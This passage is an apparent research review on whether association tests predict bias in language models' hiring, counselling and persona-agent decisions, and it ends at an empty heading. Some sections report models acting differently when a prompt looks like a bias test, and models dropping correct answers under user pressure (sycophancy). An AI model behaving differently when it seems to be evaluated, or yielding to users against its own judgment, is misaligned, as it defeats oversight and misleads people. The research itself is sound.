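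Details that a simple audit leaves out can make such a preference much larger. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using real résumés with altered names. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, four open models showed gaps of about two percentage points or less. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

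Every gap that appeared favored Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Every prompt contained some warning against bias, so the models may have overcorrected. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the same direction without a warning.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then repeated each comparison with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. When the models rated each CV alone, the gender difference was only 0.09 standard deviations and was not significant for any single model. The order of the CVs affected the choices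 more than gender did, with the models choosing the first candidate 63.5% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of a field experiment on 108 large American employers. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, deciding whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among the human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.92 points.

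Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names over White names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten favored women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also reports an advantage for female and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones. A forecast based on common prejudices would have been right only about disability.

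### Which results would the scores have forecast?

The table compares these audits with the simple forecast that models will favor White applicants and men:

| Audit | Did models favor White applicants? | Did models favor men? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan, White names more common | Yes, in most tests | Yes, in about half of tests |
| Wilson and Caliskan, equally common names | No, more often the reverse | Not reported separately |
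| Indian job ads, described by eWeek | Not reported | Yes |
| Gaebler and colleagues | No, mostly the reverse | No, the reverse |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompts | No, the reverse | No, the reverse |
| Rozado | Not tested | No, the reverse |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | No gap or the reverse | No gap or the reverse |

The forecast does badly for recent chatbots that read a full application. Its failure on the Texas applicants is debatable, because many people associate teaching with women, and a more specific gender forecast might have been right. That explanation doesn't apply to the information-technology résumés, where a stereotype about technical work should have favored men.

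Some models were given both kinds of test in different studies. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that they usually made stereotyped hiring decisions about applicants the models had invented. Those three were also tested on the Texas applications, where models usually favored minority applicants. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were clearly biased on later word lists, but in the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.3 showed no significant racial gap and Gemini slightly favored Black names. This comparison shows that clear stereotyping across a set of word lists is a poor reason to expect discrimination against Black applicants. It doesn't rule out a link between a model's race score and its racial gap, because the word lists covered more than race.

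The two forced-choice studies on gender also disagree. Bai and colleagues and Rozado both made models choose between two people, so the format alone can't explain why only Bai and colleagues' models favored the stereotyped option overall. Rozado's models had CVs to read, while Bai and colleagues' models had written the profiles themselves. Evidence like a CV might displace an association.

GPT-3.5 is a harder case for any single score. It favored White and male applicants for entry-level corporate jobs, but minority and female applicants for teaching jobs. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, and the jobs and prompts differed too. Still, a general race score would have predicted the same direction of bias in both cases and been wrong in one. Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from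 2023, and GPT-3.5 already favored minority and female applicants in Texas, so release date can't explain everything.

Associations may do better at forecasting where a bias is stronger or weaker. In Rozado's data, the models chose women more often in professions with a larger share of women (*r* = 0.48). In the older embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues tested, an occupation's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in it. If both figures held for the same professions, the correlation between association and choice would have to lie within this range:

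0.90 × 0.48 ± √[(1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.48²)] = 0.43 ± 0.38

That is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.81, so the association would help rank professions, but perhaps only slightly. It would still get the overall direction wrong. The models preferred women in all 70 professions, and carpentry was the only one where the preference wasn't significant. An evaluator could have guessed from the probe that women's advantage would be smaller in carpentry than in nursing, but would probably have concluded that the models were biased against women in carpentry.

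Even this pattern doesn't always hold. Wilson and Caliskan found that their models' preferences didn't match the makeup of the nine occupations they studied. For example, one model favored women's names for engineering jobs.

Direct questions would have better predicted the overall direction of gender bias. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work, and all ten favored female over male managers. These answers are about managers in general, so they correspond only loosely to a decision about a particular CV.

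### Agents that play a member of a group

Studies of persona agents report some of the largest disparities in this literature. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested six models in four scenarios: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber. For each scenario, the models wrote 100 personas for each gender, racial group and political position, and then played them.

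The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which groups made a given choice. In GPT-4o's protest scenario, every Black and Native American persona joined, while 99 of 100 Asian personas stayed away, for a difference of 0.99. GPT-4o showed significant differences in 11 of 12 combinations of scenario and type of group, with an average of 0.55. When the researchers described a choice and asked GPT-4o which group the person probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option, it showed significant bias in only one combination.

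The older GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, with bias in all 12 combinations under direct questioning but in only two when it played personas. Li and colleagues conclude that newer models have become better at avoiding bias in what they say but not in what their agents do. They also suggest a less worrying possibility, that GPT-3 scored low with personas because most of its agents responded the same way whatever persona they had.

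Much of the difference between groups may come from the persona, before the agent decides anything. When GPT-4o wrote a persona for the flood scenario, the prompt asked how likely the person was to evacuate, so the persona could already contain the answer. When the researchers left out that question, or supplied only a name and a group label, the gender and race differences in the flood scenario disappeared. The profiles that models write in Bai and colleagues' decision task raise a similar problem.

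The personas also give inconsistent evacuation rates. On average, 73% of the agents defined by gender evacuated, but only 39% of those defined by politics did, although real people have both a gender and political views. The agents' decisions seem to depend on what the model associates with the one label each agent is given.

Alexander and Li extended the method to everyday life with GPT-5.4. They combined activities with race, gender or politics to make 804 pairings, and GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for each. Twenty personas per group then chose between two actions. If the groups' choices didn't differ significantly, GPT-5.4 could write up to three replacement scenarios, using the previous result as feedback. They kept 506 cases after screening out scenarios that gave away the group being tested or made little sense.

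The procedure found disparities in GPT-5.4 in 506 of 804 everyday situations, or 63%. It kept searching when it failed to find one, so the figure measures how often the search succeeded, not how often GPT-5.4 is biased in everyday situations. Alexander and Li say that the atlas gives no estimate of how common such bias is.

Chance alone can't explain most of the cases. If no groups differed, four attempts at the usual 5% significance level would produce a false finding in at most about 19% of the pairings (1 − 0.95⁴). That is roughly 150 cases, far fewer than 506. The researchers also reran 306 scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups kept the same relative order in 93% and 94% of them, respectively. This is good evidence that the disparities aren't specific to GPT-5.4's decisions. However, the other models played personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so they may have followed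 stereotypes already in the text.

Many of the disparities have little to do with whether a group seems good or bad. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, such as a quieter restroom farther away. In one scenario, only 25% of very conservative personas completed the census online, compared with all of the other personas. A word list about pleasant and unpleasant traits would probably not have predicted these choices. A list that paired "conservative" with paper and "liberal" with apps might have, but the researchers did not give the models an association probe.

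### Acting out a stereotype or treating someone unfairly

The human studies are about how a person treats others, and a persona agent that acts out a stereotype hasn't discriminated in that sense. When GPT-4o plays a conservative who decides to become a plumber, it portrays conservatives as alike, but it doesn't deny anyone a place in astronaut training. Li and colleagues argue that a simulation may need some group differences. If women do evacuate more often than men, a model of disaster response that ignored this would be less accurate. That reasoning wouldn't justify a gap between identical job applicants.

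The stereotype could become unequal treatment if an agent acted on behalf of a real user. In the atlas, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as online portals, less often than White, Black and Asian personas (40% against 57%). Alexander and Li imagine an assistant that makes the same assumption about a Native American user and so might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence for a later complaint. This harm is plausible, but they didn't test an assistant with a real user, or one that had to infer the user's background.

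Much less evidence exists about agents that use tools and make choices affecting other people. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* gives personas to the agents themselves, and the benchmark by Morla and colleagues uses only single calls to the model. No published study appears to have given an association probe to tool-using agents that choose among people, sellers or messages, so whether the scores predict even the direction of these agents' bias remains untested.

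### When a prompt looks like a test

A probe and a decision could also disagree because one of them looks more like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied how six open models choose pronouns for people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction or a sentence to complete, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" for each version.

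The effect of a change in wording was measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the three pronouns' probabilities. Suppose one prompt gives "he" 70%, "she" 20% and "they" 10%, and another gives 40%, 20% and 40%. The changes are 30, 0 and 30 points, so the score is 0.30, which means 30 points of probability moved from "he" to "they". Most of the six models averaged about 0.5, though Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. Prompts that looked more like a bias test generally moved probability from "he" to "they".

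Gao and Kreiss also made small changes to prompts from earlier studies, and the measured bias often shifted or reversed. Forced choices tended to exaggerate bias compared with probabilities. Word lists also force a choice, so they may exaggerate bias too.

The experiment doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. A sensible reader might respond differently when asked for a "gendered pronoun" than when asked for the first word that comes to mind. The researchers describe "testing mode" as a change in behavior and don't claim that models have a separate internal state for tests. However, a model can recognize an association test, at least when it reasons in writing, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Lee and Lai's experiment.

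Models may behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a familiar test. If a word list and a hiring task both look like tests, their results could agree without matching ordinary use, and if only one does, a real link between them could be missed. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple prompts that resembled published audits, but a good deal with realistic ones. More careful behavior in tests could explain the difference, but the added details also changed the task itself. The bias in the realistic prompts favored Black and female applicants, so it was not the prejudice that the word lists would suggest.

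## When does an association reach a decision, and when does it not?

GPT-4's word lists predicted its decisions when both came from the same prompt. Yet many models that pair "black" with unpleasant words treat Black applicants at least as well as White ones. An association may affect a decision only under certain conditions, which would explain both results. Researchers have tested some of these, such as the form of the choice and the amount of evidence in the case. Most explanations based on a model's training are still conjectures.

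### Motive and opportunity in people

The psychologist Russell Fazio proposed two such conditions for people in 1990. Fazio and Olson explain in *The MODE model* that an attitude that comes to mind automatically will guide behavior unless the person has both the motive and the opportunity (enough time and mental energy) to think harder.

In one experiment, participants read about two department stores. One store was better overall but had the worse camera department. When participants were asked where they would buy a camera, they were more likely to pick the store with the better cameras only if they had enough time and expected to explain their choice in public. Otherwise, they tended to rely on their overall impression. In studies of prejudice, moderate drinking left people's automatic associations unchanged but made it harder for them to hold back prejudiced responses.

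People who are motivated to control prejudice sometimes overcorrect. On a questionnaire about racism, highly motivated people with negative automatic reactions to Black faces gave less prejudiced answers than those with positive reactions. Overcorrection could hide a real effect when everyone is analyzed together. Suppose associations correlate with discrimination at 0.3 among unmotivated people and at −0.3 among motivated people. If the two groups are the same size and otherwise alike, the overall correlation is zero, even though the association influences behavior in both.

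Fazio's theory can suggest experiments on language models, but it can't predict their results. Models have only rough counterparts to the theory's two conditions. Training against biased answers resembles a motive, and written reasoning resembles an opportunity to deliberate. But a model doesn't get tired or drunk, and it produces its reasoning with the same weights that hold the association, so longer reasoning could also give the association more chances to affect the answer. No one has shown that a model first forms a biased response and then overrides it.

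### Choosing between two people or judging one

Bai and colleagues repeated their decision test on GPT-4 without the comparison. GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to a single option, such as whether a female student should study science. The paper calls the results yes-to-no ratios, but its examples suggest that they are shares of yes answers:

| Person | Yes to the unfavorable option | Yes to the favorable option |
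|---|---|---|
| From a marginalized group | 85% | 97% |
| From another group | 59% | 93% |

When GPT-4 judged people one at a time, it offered the favorable option to nearly everyone, but it gave the unfavorable option to people from marginalized groups 26 percentage points more often than to others. In the relative test, 65.2% of its decisions were stereotyped, which amounts to a gap of about 30 points on both options. Relative decisions do reveal more bias on average, as Bai and colleagues conclude, but judging people separately seems to have removed the bias mainly from the favorable option.

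They suggest that relative decisions may be more biased because models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. This conjecture is not very convincing, since those people compare answers, not applicants. A simpler explanation is that a yes-or-no question lets both people have the better option, while a forced choice doesn't.

A model can still favor some groups when it judges people separately. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, activities and hobbies that hinted at ethnicity and gender. Eighteen models compared each version with a neutral résumé and also scored it on its own. In the comparisons, the win rates of the most and least favored groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. In the separate scoring, the groups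 differed by 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score for a job. Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest in both.

The two gaps measure different things, so we shouldn't read much into how close they are. But they show that separate scoring can disadvantage a group, at least if an employer interviews only the top scorers, because ranking people by score turns small differences back into a choice between them.

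Tan and colleagues allowed ties and Bai and colleagues did not, which may matter more than whether the model sees one person or two. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of résumés that were identical except that one included a section hinting at the applicant's ethnic background. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. The forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, less than half the four-fifths threshold that American courts use.

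When asked directly, the models identified the applicant's background from the hints 76% of the time, and always when the hint was explicit. But when they scored résumés separately, the scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the forced-choice gap spurious, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure prejudice. But if an employer with one vacancy asks the model to break a tie between two applicants, a gap of that size would harm people whatever its cause.

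An association can also reach an absolute decision if the job description evokes it. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six models scored candidates from 1 to 10 for advertised jobs. The advertisements used either "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, or "communal" language, which stresses those such as cooperation. Women averaged 6.72 with agentic wording and 7.53 with communal wording, while the wording made no difference to men's scores. This fits a stereotype that links assertiveness with men. But the experiment varied the advertisement, not the strength of the association, so it doesn't show that models with a stronger association penalize women more.

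### Thin and detailed evidence

We might expect a stereotype to matter most when a model has little other information. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by describing students either vaguely or with concrete measures of performance. The average size of the bias was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones. For socioeconomic groups it fell from 0.31 to 0.08, and for racial groups from 0.15 to 0.06.

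The direction of the bias could change too. When descriptions were vague but positive, models blamed immigrant students for a lack of effort more than they blamed the comparison students. When descriptions gave neutral figures, models judged the immigrant students' effort more sympathetically. A probe that found a link between immigrants and laziness would have correctly predicted only the first judgment. The descriptions also differed in how favorable they were, so precision may not explain the whole reversal.

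Research on other kinds of influence somewhat supports the idea that ambiguity matters. *AMEL* (2026) found that earlier messages in a conversation shifted models' judgments by 0.28 standard deviations on ambiguous items, 0.16 on clearly positive items and almost nothing on clearly negative ones. However, the models' answers didn't vary on most of the items that a human had labeled ambiguous, so a case that looks unclear to a person may not be unclear to a model.

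*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) had models evaluate texts that carried irrelevant labels, such as the author's age or education. The labels shifted about 23% of verdicts on a benchmark with open-ended criteria and 18% on another. But labels for the author's gender had no systematic effect on either, so not every association affects verdicts, even when the criteria are open-ended.

People can be biased even when they have detailed information about an applicant. Fazio and Olson describe a study in which participants read résumés, essays and questionnaires from applicants to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer program. Participants' automatic reactions to race still predicted how they rated Black applicants relative to White applicants with matching credentials. In language models, Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps after they added to the prompt a description of the company, which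 gave no more evidence about the applicants.

Detailed files may also have limited the effect of surnames in the Chilean study. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the models with the strongest associations, inferred a status from every elite surname even when Abdullah X let them decline, so they weren't simply unwilling to infer anything from a surname. But every file was detailed, so the study can't show what these models would do with a surname and little else.

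### Reasoning before answering

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones gave the Word Association Test to four families of models with and without step-by-step reasoning, 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
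| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All four | 0.488 | 0.299 |

The comparisons are cleanest for Claude and Gemini, because a setting turns reasoning on or off in the same model. For GPT, the researchers had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the drop. For Llama, they added an instruction to think step by step.

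Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and almost none on associations with skin tone or weight. Some nonsocial associations also stayed about as strong when models reasoned. For example, models still paired neutral words that tend to appear near bad things, such as "cause", with unpleasant words, and neutral words that tend to appear near good things, such as "restore", with pleasant words. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken all associations.

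Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values about social groups that a model learned in training. It may also help a model recognize a bias test, which could lower its score without changing how it treats applicants. Apsel and Jones did not measure decisions, and they say the link between these scores and real outcomes needs further study.

Studies that measured decisions found mixed results. When Tan and colleagues asked models for a short rationale before each verdict or score, the average gap between groups rose slightly, to 7.2 points in both formats. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend.

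*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) had models write programs that make decisions about hiring, college admission and medical care. Reasoning reduced bias, generally more when a prompt told an ordinary model to think step by step than when a model had reasoning built in. With reasoning, the medical programs still had a bias score of 0.54, down from 0.81. On the word lists, however, a step-by-step prompt did not change Llama's scores, while Claude's scores were much lower with built-in reasoning. The studies used different models, but they give little reason to assume that reasoning changes association scores and decisions in the same way.

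An average can also hide new biases. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports that reasoning removed some differences between matched cases but created others that were five times as large per pair. Suppose reasoning removes a two-point gap from each of five pairs of applicants and creates a ten-point gap in a sixth. The average gap stays the same, but one applicant is now much worse off.

### What training changes

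Training can stop an association from reaching a decision by making the model refuse to decide. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused about 20% of decision prompts but no word lists. They refused decisions about guilt and weapons most often.

Refusals make it hard to know how biased the decisions would be without them. For every 100 prompts, the models refused about 20 and made a stereotyped choice in about 52 of the other 80. If they had answered every prompt, the rate of stereotyped choices could have been between about 52% and 72%. A company that reworded its prompts to avoid refusals might therefore get more or fewer biased decisions than the published average suggests.

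Training can also change what a model says about a group without changing how it responds to subtler cues. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When race was explicit, the models associated African Americans with positive traits such as "brilliant". When only the dialect of a text suggested the speaker's race, they associated the speaker with negative traits such as "lazy".

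Training feedback might even reinforce such a prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often gave lower scores to text in African American Language. Nobody has yet shown that these lower scores cause the negative associations.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. When the model was asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt and weapons, alignment cut its stereotyped answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to pair the words itself, alignment raised its stereotyped answers from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% means no bias.

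The researchers think that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colors when the context is ambiguous, so its training against racial bias has no effect. To test this, they copied the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal activity for these words into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. With activity from the word-pairing task, the aligned model favored color, while the version without alignment showed little preference.

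They then replaced the activity for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing task with activity from a phrase clearly about race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%.

These experiments are good evidence that reading the words as racial lowers the score. They are weaker evidence about why a model can give fair direct answers but biased word pairings, because 61.1% of the 8B model's direct answers were stereotyped to begin with. Fine-tuning reduced bias in direct answers and on BBQ, but the team didn't test hiring or similar decisions. Forscher and colleagues' work on people is a reason not to assume that such decisions would improve along with the score.

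The team's result about names may be the most useful for forecasting hiring decisions. When the word-pairing task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", only 38.5% of the aligned 70B model's answers were biased against the Black names. This might explain why models that give very biased answers for color words so often favor applicants with Black names. It can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-4's relative hiring decisions followed the stereotype even though its associations with minority names also leaned against it.

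*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) credits alignment training with keeping demographic details from changing most model decisions across ten domains. Changing those details reversed only 2.2% of decisions by 11 models on average, and at most 4.7% in any domain, which is within the study's 5% allowance for noise. Irrelevant signs of authority reversed 5.8%. All 11 models had already gone through alignment training, so the study can't show how much of the result is due to it.

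### From knowing to acting inside a model

A model may have learned an association and still not use it. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, looked for where in a model this happens. They asked questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or an equally experienced white American to give a talk on feng shui, with "either" as a third possible answer. In a second version of each question, they replaced the person whose culture matched the topic with someone from an unrelated culture. Any change in the answer must then come from the link between culture and topic.

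They scored each answer by the log of the odds that the model would say "either":

*S* = ln[*P*(either) / *P*(one of the two people)]

Suppose the probability of "either" is 90% when neither person has a link to the topic and 60% when one does. The association then moves the decision by 1.79, as *S* falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

The researchers then dropped the festival and asked a knowledge question: which of the two identities was more closely associated with the topic. In all eight models, the association shifted these answers at least three times as much as it shifted the decisions. Gemma 2 9B picked the matching identity in 89% of the knowledge questions but only 26% of the decisions, a gap of 0.63. The gap ranged from 0.22 to 0.63 in the four models trained to follow instructions, and from 0.32 to 0.56 in the versions without that training. Instruction training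 therefore can't be the only reason that models leave associations unused.

To trace how associations affect decisions, the researchers examined attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In each model, they found two or three heads that seemed to connect the culture with the topic. Blocking that connection weakened the association's effect on decisions by 9% to 23%, while blocking randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads therefore contribute, but most of the effect must come through other paths in the model. In most of the models, blocking them also weakened the answers to knowledge questions at least as much, so the researchers haven't found a mechanism that separates what a model knows from how it decides.

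In the benchmark, choosing the Chinese speaker is the correct answer because the association is relevant to the topic. A harmful stereotype about a job applicant might affect decisions differently, but Floro and Benedetto did not test one.

An association can also change an answer when the associated concept has nothing to do with the person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) asked nine models to guess the gender of someone who had, for example, either shopped at a flower shop or walked past one. They tested 124 concepts, all stereotypically male or female. When the person was only near something stereotypically female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, a concept's mere presence in the scene had 73% as much effect on answers as the person's direct involvement with it.

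The figure was 81% in four models whose probabilities the researchers could examine. In these models, the odds of a pronoun of the stereotyped gender rose by a factor of about 1.9 when a concept was merely present and 2.2 when the person engaged with it. These results make it more plausible that GPT-4's word lists influenced the decisions that followed them in the same prompt.

But guessing a stranger's gender is very different from judging an applicant. The prompts were a sentence or two long and contained no real evidence, so little besides a stray word could influence the guess. Nobody has tested whether mentioning a flower shop elsewhere in a case file would change a hiring decision. If it did, an evaluator could measure the link between women and flowers perfectly and still miss the bias, because they wouldn't know which stray words the file would contain.

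## Do association probes predict better than asking the model what it would do?

An evaluator who wants to know how a model will treat job applicants could ask it directly instead of using word lists. Critics of the IAT argue that because questionnaires are easy to give, an indirect test has to improve on their predictions. For models, the kind of direct question matters. Some questions are about general attitudes, such as whether women are too easily offended, and others are about what the model intends to do in a particular task.

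### Questions about attitudes

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They then compared the scores with the models' responses to ordinary requests, leaving out one model that didn't follow the instructions well enough.

To measure sexism in behavior, the researchers had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. The ages and occupations were the same in both sets. They counted stereotypically male words, such as "leader", and stereotypically female words, such as "warm", and calculated how much the odds of each kind differed between the two sets. A score above 1 means the letters followed the stereotype. All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

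The test for racism had users who differed only in race ask which neighborhoods to live in. Each model answered 200 requests about ten American cities, choosing from lists of 20 neighborhoods. The score was the gap between the neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users on an index that adds up seven indicators, including income, rent and unemployment. It ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B, which is almost no gap, to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, an average of almost half a standard deviation per indicator.

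For both sexism and racism, the questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behavior, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters. The correlations for moral values were negative or weakly positive.

The questionnaires were noisy. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. But noise pulls a correlation toward zero, so it doesn't explain why the correlation for racism was negative. Model size is a more likely explanation, because within a family the larger models tended to have lower racism scores and larger gaps. A small model that hasn't learned which neighborhoods are wealthy can't steer anyone toward them, while a large one may have learned both that and the approved answers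 to a questionnaire.

The racism questionnaire also doesn't match the task well. It asks, for instance, whether Black Americans try hard enough, but a model may recommend a poorer neighborhood to a Black user because of a guess about where Black people live.

The sexism result deserves less weight because of how the researchers scored the letters. Their printed list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so "her work" adds a female word to a letter's count and "his work" doesn't. If they counted the list as printed, part of every model's score reflects English pronouns.

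Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that questionnaires can agree with one another and still fail to predict behavior. Across eight open models, two values questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, and two personality questionnaires agreed at 0.77. The researchers then ranked the same values and traits using the probability each model assigned to various replies to real users' queries. These rankings correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.11 to 0.31.

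Questionnaire items contain obvious clues to what they measure, so a model can recognize the topic and give a consistent, socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide the topic, the answers became less consistent. In people, though, the same kind of questionnaire helped predict which replies they identified with, so the replies had some relation to the traits.

### Questions about one task

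Broad questions predict specific acts poorly in people too, and most early work on models relied on them. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared personality questionnaires with behavior in 12 models. Only about 24% of the links between the two were significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, which is about the rate expected by chance.

Some of the same researchers then tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which asked 11 models about a named task and strategy, such as whether they intended to play a card game cautiously. The card game measured risk-taking. A second task measured sycophancy, here defined as dropping an answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagrees. A third measured how honestly a model reports its confidence in its answers to factual questions.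 The fourth was a text version of the IAT covering six kinds of stereotype, in which the model wrote one of two group names after each word in a list.

For each task, the questions named one of two contrasting strategies, and the researchers scored behavior by how well it fit that strategy. They repeated this under different temperatures, random seeds and opening instructions, which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behavior per model and task. The correlations are within each model, so they measure whether a model's behavior varies with its answers and can't show which model behaves best.

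| Task | Self-report | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | Attitude toward the strategy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Word associations | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, self-reports had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the first three tasks, which allow a deliberate choice. This is close to the 0.47 typical of intentions in people, but the average also includes attitudes and other answers. Intentions alone had correlations of 0.22, 0.47 and 0.56. Personality traits did not predict behavior on these tasks. Their best correlations were 0.06 to 0.07, and every confidence interval included zero.

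### What asking does to the answer

Models' answers about themselves predicted their sycophancy only when the questions and the test shared a conversation, because the questions changed the behavior. In a fresh conversation, models gave in to the user 55% of the time. They gave in 43% of the time after questions about deferring to the user, 17% after a personality questionnaire that never mentioned the task, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. An evaluator who asks and tests in the same conversation could conclude that a model resists pressure when it usually gives in.

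With all four tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link in any of the other nine. The link that remained for honesty also depends on a few models. It was between 0.86 and 0.97 in three models and 0.15 or less in seven others.

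Kocielnik and colleagues offer little evidence for their suggestion that self-reports could still help someone choose between models. Of the seven coefficients they report for differences between models on these task-specific questions, only the one for intentions in the card game was significant.

### The backward result for associations

The correlation of −0.59 means that models stating a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and then show it more. The researchers think safety training has changed what models state about bias more than it has changed their associations. The pattern was strongest in two Claude models, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.95, and almost absent in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

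Much of this correlation could come from the scoring, however. In this invented example, a model completes the word list with the same bias whatever the questions were about:

| Strategy named in the questions | Stated intention to follow it (1 to 7) | Bias in the word list (0 to 1) | Fit with the named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased sorting | 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fast, intuitive sorting | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

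In the example, intention and fit correlate perfectly at −1 even though the behavior never changed. The real data are similar, in that the points form two clusters, one for each strategy, and stated intentions differed far more between strategies than the word lists did. Across matched pairs, the correlation using raw bias scores was 0.16, a weak link in the same direction. Between models, the coefficient was −0.03. The safer conclusion is that a stated intention to avoid bias carried almost no information about how biased the word list would be.

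The word-list scores were highly repeatable. Scores from a fresh conversation correlated at 0.98 with scores taken after a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for the card game and −0.02 for sycophancy. Scoring by strategy may inflate the 0.98 as well, but the raw level of bias was also similar in both sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.91 in a fresh conversation and 0.86 after the questionnaire.

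Repeatability is an advantage for an association probe because earlier text is less likely to distort the reading. But in this experiment the word list was the behavior to be predicted, and none of the four tasks involved choosing between applicants, patients or borrowers. The 0.98 is therefore evidence that the measure is stable, but not that it predicts decisions.

### Costs and blind spots

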